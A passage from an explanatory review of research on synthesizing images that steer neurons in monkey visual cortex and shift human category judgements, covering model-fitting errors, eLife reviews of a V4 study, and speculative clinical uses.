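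Some ways of changing what people see may also work only for some people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human* (2025) used images near a network's boundary between two categories. Adjusting a network to a group's answers improved its accuracy in predicting them by about 4%, and adjusting it further to each individual added about 2%, so most of the measured improvement came from what people had in common.

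### Whether the reports are mistakes

If a program adds scales and a fin to a photograph of a dog and a person calls it a fish, the person is wrong about what was photographed but may have described the altered picture quite well. In the classic attack on a classifier, by contrast, the picture still looks like a dog to everyone, but the network classifies it as something else.

*L-WISE* (2024), a follow-up that uses similar image changes to help people learn categories, discusses this problem. Its program strengthens the correct category instead of a wrong one. This might make real features easier to see, or it might add features that were never there, which the paper calls hallucinations. A higher score on the learning task does not show which of these happened.

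The answer depends partly on whether people can tell the picture is altered. The coherent shapes that robust networks tend to make could be quite visible at size 30. The participants could choose only one of nine labels, so they couldn't report seeing an odd-looking dog or a mixture of dog and fish. The experiment shows that a fairly small change can control which label people choose, but not that they believed they were looking at an ordinary photograph of a fish.

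Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo warn that such methods could help someone disrupt other people's perception subtly and without their consent. A visible alteration could still mislead a person who glances at a picture, but it would be easier to notice and reject.

### Sensitive neurons and steadier reports

These results seem to clash with the recordings from IT, where Guo and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues strongly changed the firing of sites with small alterations to photographs. Large shifts in people's answers took much bigger changes. But the experiments differ in more than size:

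| Experiment | Change per pixel or colour value (grey levels) | Network that designed the change | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Up to 6.6 | Refitted to the same sites over six days | Firing of single IT sites |
| Yuan and colleagues | 14 to 28 | Fitted once to 22 neurons, or not fitted to neurons | Neural patterns, and people's choice between two categories |
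| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | About 20 at size 30 | Robust, with no fitting to people's answers | People's choice among nine categories |

The choice of network could account for part of the difference. Guo and colleagues kept refitting their network to the neurons' responses, but the networks in the human experiments were not comparably refitted to people's answers. Smaller alterations made with better-fitted networks might change people's reports, so 30 is an upper limit on the size of alteration needed.

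The results also depend on what the researchers measured. An attack on one site can put its whole change into the pattern that affects that site most. If each of 100 neurons is sensitive to a different, unrelated pattern, and a change of size 3 is enough to move one neuron by the desired amount, then moving all 100 by that amount takes a change of size 30. This is because the combined size of unrelated patterns grows with the square root of their number. Real neurons are sensitive to overlapping patterns and respond nonlinearly, so this estimate is rough, but it shows how a category judgement could be steadier than the neurons it depends on.

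The conflict between the IT recordings and human judgements looks smaller still when both are compared with the same kinds of network. IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network and slightly more sensitive than units in a robust one. People needed changes 11 to 19 times as large as ordinary classifiers did in Yuan's face tests, and about twice as large as a robust network did in the nine-category task. These ratios can't be compared exactly, because firing rates and category choices are measured on different scales, but they indicate that single IT sites and human judgements are roughly similar in sensitivity, far less sensitive than ordinary networks and fairly close to robust ones.

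None of these experiments recorded both neural activity and category reports from the same individual. Yuan's team came closest by using the same pictures for both, but they recorded neurons in monkeys and collected reports from people. Recording from IT while a trained monkey chooses between categories could show whether its choice changes when the pattern of neural activity does.

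## Where the fitted networks go wrong and what simulation cannot show

The experiments on single neurons relied on a fitted network, except where researchers evolved images using the neuron's own firing. Many of these networks predicted responses to new photographs fairly well but overestimated responses to the images computed from the networks. Searching for the image with the highest predicted response favors images whose responses the network overestimates, and these can rank above images that would drive the neuron more strongly.

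### Two models that agree on photographs

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* explains the problem with a linear model, which predicts a response by multiplying each feature of an image by a weight and summing the results. Testing the model on photographs checks the weights only for combinations of features found in photographs. But synthesizing an image changes each feature in proportion to its weight, including weights that photographs hardly test.

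Suppose images have two features, the amount of a coarse pattern and the amount of a fine one. Across photographs, the coarse pattern varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the fine pattern with a standard deviation of only 0.05. A neuron fires at 40 spikes per second on average, plus 10 for each unit of the coarse pattern, and does not respond to the fine pattern at all. Researchers record one response to each of 1,000 photographs, with noise of 20 spikes per second, and estimate both weights by regression. The typical error in a weight is

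20 / (standard deviation of the feature × √1,000)

This comes to 0.6 for the coarse pattern and 13 for the fine one.

Suppose two teams fit models to separate recordings of this neuron. Both get the coarse weight right, but by chance model A gives the fine pattern a weight of +13 and model B gives it −13. Their predictions for new photographs correlate at 0.99. Each team then computes its best image under a contrast limit: the squares of the amounts of coarse and fine pattern can add up to at most 9.

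| Image | Model A predicts | Model B predicts | The neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph one standard deviation above average in both patterns | 51 | 49 | 50 |
| Best image according to A | 89 | 27 | 58 |
| Best image according to B | 27 | 89 | 58 |
| Coarse pattern alone | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The image computed from model A contains 48 times as much of the fine pattern as the photograph does. The last row also explains the odd earlier finding that some networks cannot control neurons but can predict which images from other networks will work. Both models correctly predict the response to an image without the fine pattern, but computing an image from either model would never have produced that one.

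Real networks have many weights that photographs test poorly. With 100 fine patterns instead of one, and errors of typical size in all of them, the example gives these results:

| Photographs recorded | Correlation with the neuron's true responses to new photographs | Predicted rate for the best image | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 421 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 164 | 47 |
| 100,000 | 0.998 | 88 | 59 |

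An improvement from 0.98 to 0.998 more than doubles the rise in the neuron's firing, though it would look trivial in a test on photographs.

Researchers often penalize large weights, which would shrink the fine ones in this example. The penalty helps less in a deep network, where a faint pattern in the pixels can cause a large change in the features before the readout applies any weights. McNeal and Ratan Murty used such a penalty to fit their models of human brain scans, but the models built on standard networks were still fragile.

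A better remedy is to show the neuron the image that failed. In the example with one fine pattern, showing model A's best image once provides as much information about the fine weight as showing roughly 2,300 photographs, because the information grows with the square of the amount of the pattern. Guo and colleagues benefited from this when they refitted their network during six days of attacks on IT. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes the same approach in V4, where Cowley's team alternated between recording neurons and retraining the large network that they later derived their small ones from.

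### Ranking models by how well they control neurons

Prince and colleagues cite surveys in which hundreds of networks predicted responses in higher visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another. To tell such models apart, they used feature accentuation, which alters a photograph along a fitted model's gradient until the predicted response reaches a chosen level. The method uses no image generator, so a generator's biases cannot influence the result.

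*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models fitted to responses to 800 photographs. The robust ResNet-50 controlled IT sites much more reliably than the standard one, although the two predicted responses to photographs about equally well. The researchers report testing the images on the same monkey the next day under identical recording conditions, so a change in the setup is unlikely to explain the difference.

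A larger comparison covered ten networks and five macaques, with recordings from V4, anterior IT and V3, which comes before V4. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports that all the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to photographs with similar accuracy, but their altered images looked very different. The adversarially trained networks controlled the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some recording channels. These networks included a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another, so the advantage of robust training is not limited to ResNets. The conference abstract does not give scores for individual networks.

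Robust networks might do better partly because they change the picture more, but that can't be the whole explanation. McNeal and Ratan Murty had to make much larger changes to shift a robust model's prediction as far as a standard model's. When a standard model's prediction reaches its target, the picture may hardly have changed, which leaves the neuron little to respond to. But in the nine-category experiment on people, changes designed with a standard network had little effect even when they were as large as the effective ones from a robust network.

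Researchers can also compute images on which two models disagree as much as possible. In *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (Wang, 2025), images for which the standard ResNet-50 predicted high firing and the robust one predicted low firing reduced the firing of IT neurons, and images with the opposite predictions increased it. In both cases, firing changed in the direction the robust model predicted. A small change to an image is enough to raise the standard network's prediction, so most of the change in the first set of images probably served to lower the robust network's prediction. The reduced firing therefore doesn't show that features peculiar to the standard network suppress neurons.

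All of these comparisons measure how well a model predicts the direction and order of the responses. A model could have a high correlation while predicting increases several times too large, so the ranking doesn't show which network would come closest to a requested firing rate. The ranking also depends on the neurons chosen, since both groups tested only the most reliable sites.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than control of a neuron. McNeal and Ratan Murty compared the directions in pixel space to which each model was most sensitive. The directions were almost perpendicular for standard networks and overlapped more for robust ones. But all the robust networks were versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of adversarial training, so the overlap may come from their shared design rather than from anything in the brain.

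### The eLife reviews of the V4 study

Reviewers raised a similar concern about the study of single V4 neurons by Willeke and colleagues, which eLife published in February 2026. In its assessment, eLife called the evidence "generally solid" but asked for further controls, including tests of how much the results depend on modelling choices.

The first of the two reviewers accepts the network's average correlation of 0.43 with recorded responses as reliable, but asks how the remaining error affects the conclusions. A correlation of 0.43 corresponds to 18% of the variance. Most of the rest was real tuning that the network missed rather than noise, because the researchers averaged 40 to 50 presentations of each test photograph in their main recordings. The image accounted for about a third of the variance in a typical neuron's single responses, so after 40 repeats noise would make up only about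 5% of the variance in the average.

Both reviewers object that the study used only ResNet-50. The preferred images could reflect that architecture or its training photographs, as well as the neurons. This is a serious worry because, in an earlier comparison by Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, images computed from one kind of V4 model reached only about half to two thirds of the best response on another kind.

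The reviewers also suspect circular reasoning in one of the paper's main claims, that V4 neurons fall into groups resembling the features of artificial vision systems. Each model neuron is a weighted combination of ResNet-50's features, so its preferred image can only contain things ResNet-50 detects. Some resemblance to artificial networks would appear whatever the neurons preferred. The second reviewer proposes examining the groups ResNet-50 produces before being fitted to V4, and repeating the analysis with other types of network.

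The first reviewer also notes that the paper does not discuss adversarial training and that its closed-loop sample was small. Willeke's team grouped the preferred images of 889 neurons but tested synthetic images in the animal on only 55. The second reviewer praises this test because other studies often omit it, but asks whether a shared electrical reference could have made neurons on the same probe look more alike than they were.

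These objections weaken the claims about what V4 neurons prefer in general more than the evidence that synthetic images can drive them. The 55 neurons fired more to the synthetic images from each network than to the photographic crops. eLife lists the paper as "Not revised", and the reviews appear without a reply from the researchers.

### Tests that never return to the animal

*Letting the neural code speak*, from May 2026, describes 438 V1 and 205 V4 neurons in words and tests every description on fitted networks. For each neuron, a network predicted the responses to 1.2 million photographs. Google's language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for the 15 photographs with the highest predictions and condensed them into a short account of what the neuron prefers. For one V4 neuron, this was a prominent eye-like shape with high contrast. Gemini then turned the account into prompts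 for the image generator Imagen 4.0. A program shifted, rotated and resized each generated picture to get the most extreme prediction from the same fitted network.

The researchers did the same with the 15 lowest-ranked photographs for neurons that had enough baseline activity to suppress. As a control, they applied the shifting, rotating and resizing to random photographs:

| Area and aim | Threshold in the predicted responses to photographs | Neurons that passed with pictures made from descriptions | Neurons that passed with random photographs |
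|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excite | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, excite | Above the 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, excite | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, excite | Above the 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, suppress | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, suppress | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The 95th percentile is a modest target. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs score above it, so reaching it does not make a picture a superstimulus, even for the model.

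A neuron also counted as a success if its best picture passed, which gave it several chances. Even without repositioning, ten random photographs would include at least one above the 95th percentile 40% of the time. The control figure was only 8.8%, so the random photographs probably didn't get as many chances. But luck cannot explain most of the effect, because without repositioning it would take about 185 random photographs per neuron for 84.4% of neurons to pass the 99th percentile.

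The test does show that a few sentences can hold enough information to recreate pictures at the same extreme of the network's predictions. The predictions for these pictures are also less likely to depend on a fine pattern than those for directly computed images, because the program never adjusts individual pixels to change the network's output. The result for suppression in V1 may be weak because an exact orientation or stripe width is hard to put into words and hard for a generator to draw.

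The test cannot reveal an error that affects the choice of photographs. Suppose a network has wrongly learned that a neuron prefers eyes, when the neuron responds to any dark disc with a bright spot in it. The network would rank photographs of eyes highest, Gemini would describe eyes, Imagen would draw them, and the network would give the drawings high scores. The results would be consistent at every step, even though no one had checked them against the neuron.

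The researchers acknowledge much of this. The captioning model, the image generator and the network behind the V4 model were all trained on pictures that overlap heavily with ImageNet, which is also the source of the search photographs. They regard recordings from animals as an essential next step. Their main reasons for confidence are that they excluded poorly predicted neurons and that Willeke's team had validated similar models in animals, though only for those 55 neurons, all in V4. The V1 results have some independent support, because the descriptions mention orientation and stripe width, which decades of recordings had already shown to matter.

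A rough calculation indicates how much of the effect might disappear in real neurons. If predicted and real responses follow bell curves and correlate at 0.61, the value from Willeke's closed-loop test, a picture predicted to fall at the 99th percentile would pass the neuron's real 95th percentile about 39% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, the lowest that the May 2026 study accepted, it would do so 22% of the time. Recordings have shown a loss of this kind. The photographs that Gondur and colleagues chose to excite V4 neurons ranked in the top dozen of 500,000 by predicted response, but for the typical neuron they beat only 98.5% of random photographs.

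Simulation is more informative when one network is used to synthesize the images and a different one predicts the responses to them. For the predictions, Chen and colleagues used a second set of models built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. An error peculiar to the first network should not raise the second network's prediction. However, they measured the accuracy of both on about 1,000 photographs, so the two could still share errors that photographs don't reveal.

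### What the method requires now

To control chosen neurons, researchers first need recordings from the same brain. For the steering experiments in IT, Gaziv and colleagues implanted two or three arrays of 96 electrodes in each monkey, yet typically found only about ten sites reliable enough to use. Fitting the network thus required surgery, although the researchers call the method noninvasive because the pictures reach the brain through the eyes.

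Driving a whole brain region is less demanding than driving a few chosen neurons. Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* describes a test of BrainDiVE, which uses a network fitted to brain scans to guide a diffusion model. Its images produced strong responses in the intended regions of 12 new people, and those regions distinguished between categories more sharply than they did with natural images. Driving a region that most people share therefore does not require recordings from each person. However, a region contains millions of neurons, and this result does not help with targeting a few of them.

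The electrodes also have to keep recording the same neurons until the images are ready. In Willeke's experiments, a third of the neurons the team could track failed the test for stable responses within a single day. Permanently implanted arrays last longer, but they usually mix signals from several neurons at each site.

Gaze is another constraint. The monkeys kept their eyes on a spot, so the researchers knew which part of the picture would fall on each receptive field. If a person were looking around freely, the system would have to predict where their eyes would land, because a change designed for one view doesn't generally work for another.

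It would then have very little time. At 10 milliseconds a step, the 5,000 steps that Gaziv and colleagues typically used would take 50 seconds per picture, or 250 times as long as a typical 200-millisecond fixation. A network trained to produce the change in one step might be fast enough, but in the IT experiments the researchers computed every altered picture in advance.

### Mood treatment and augmented-reality glasses

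In 2019, Bashivan told Science News that images made to control neurons might lead to treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and other mood problems. The article compares the idea to light therapy for seasonal depression. Gaziv and colleagues later suggested delivering subtle changes through augmented-reality glasses or ordinary screens. They hope that changes in IT could affect connected areas such as the amygdala or the prefrontal cortex while leaving normal vision mostly undisturbed, but they call this speculative.

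Glasses would have to capture the scene, predict the next fixation and compute a new change before the eyes moved on. They would also need a network fitted to recordings from neurons that nobody can currently record without surgery. A film on a screen would need those recordings too, but it would be easier because a program could prepare changes for many possible gaze positions in advance.

A treatment for anxiety would also need a target pattern of IT activity, which the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues do not identify. They controlled only a tiny fraction of IT, and they accept that influencing a person's internal state may require taking the whole IT population into account.

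Images that target a whole brain region do not require the surgery. The closest test so far is the amygdala experiment by Chen and colleagues. Their synthetic images did no better than well-chosen photographs, and they did not measure mood. A clinical trial would have to compare synthetic images with ordinary pictures of the same kind, such as smiling faces, and measure patients' symptoms as well as their brain activity.

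Laboratory research is a more realistic use. Arash Afraz, a neuroscientist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Science News that researchers can use images to induce a chosen pattern of activity without inserting a brain-stimulating device. If a monkey already has recording electrodes and has learned to hold its gaze, researchers can prepare the images overnight and test the next day how the pattern affects its behaviour.
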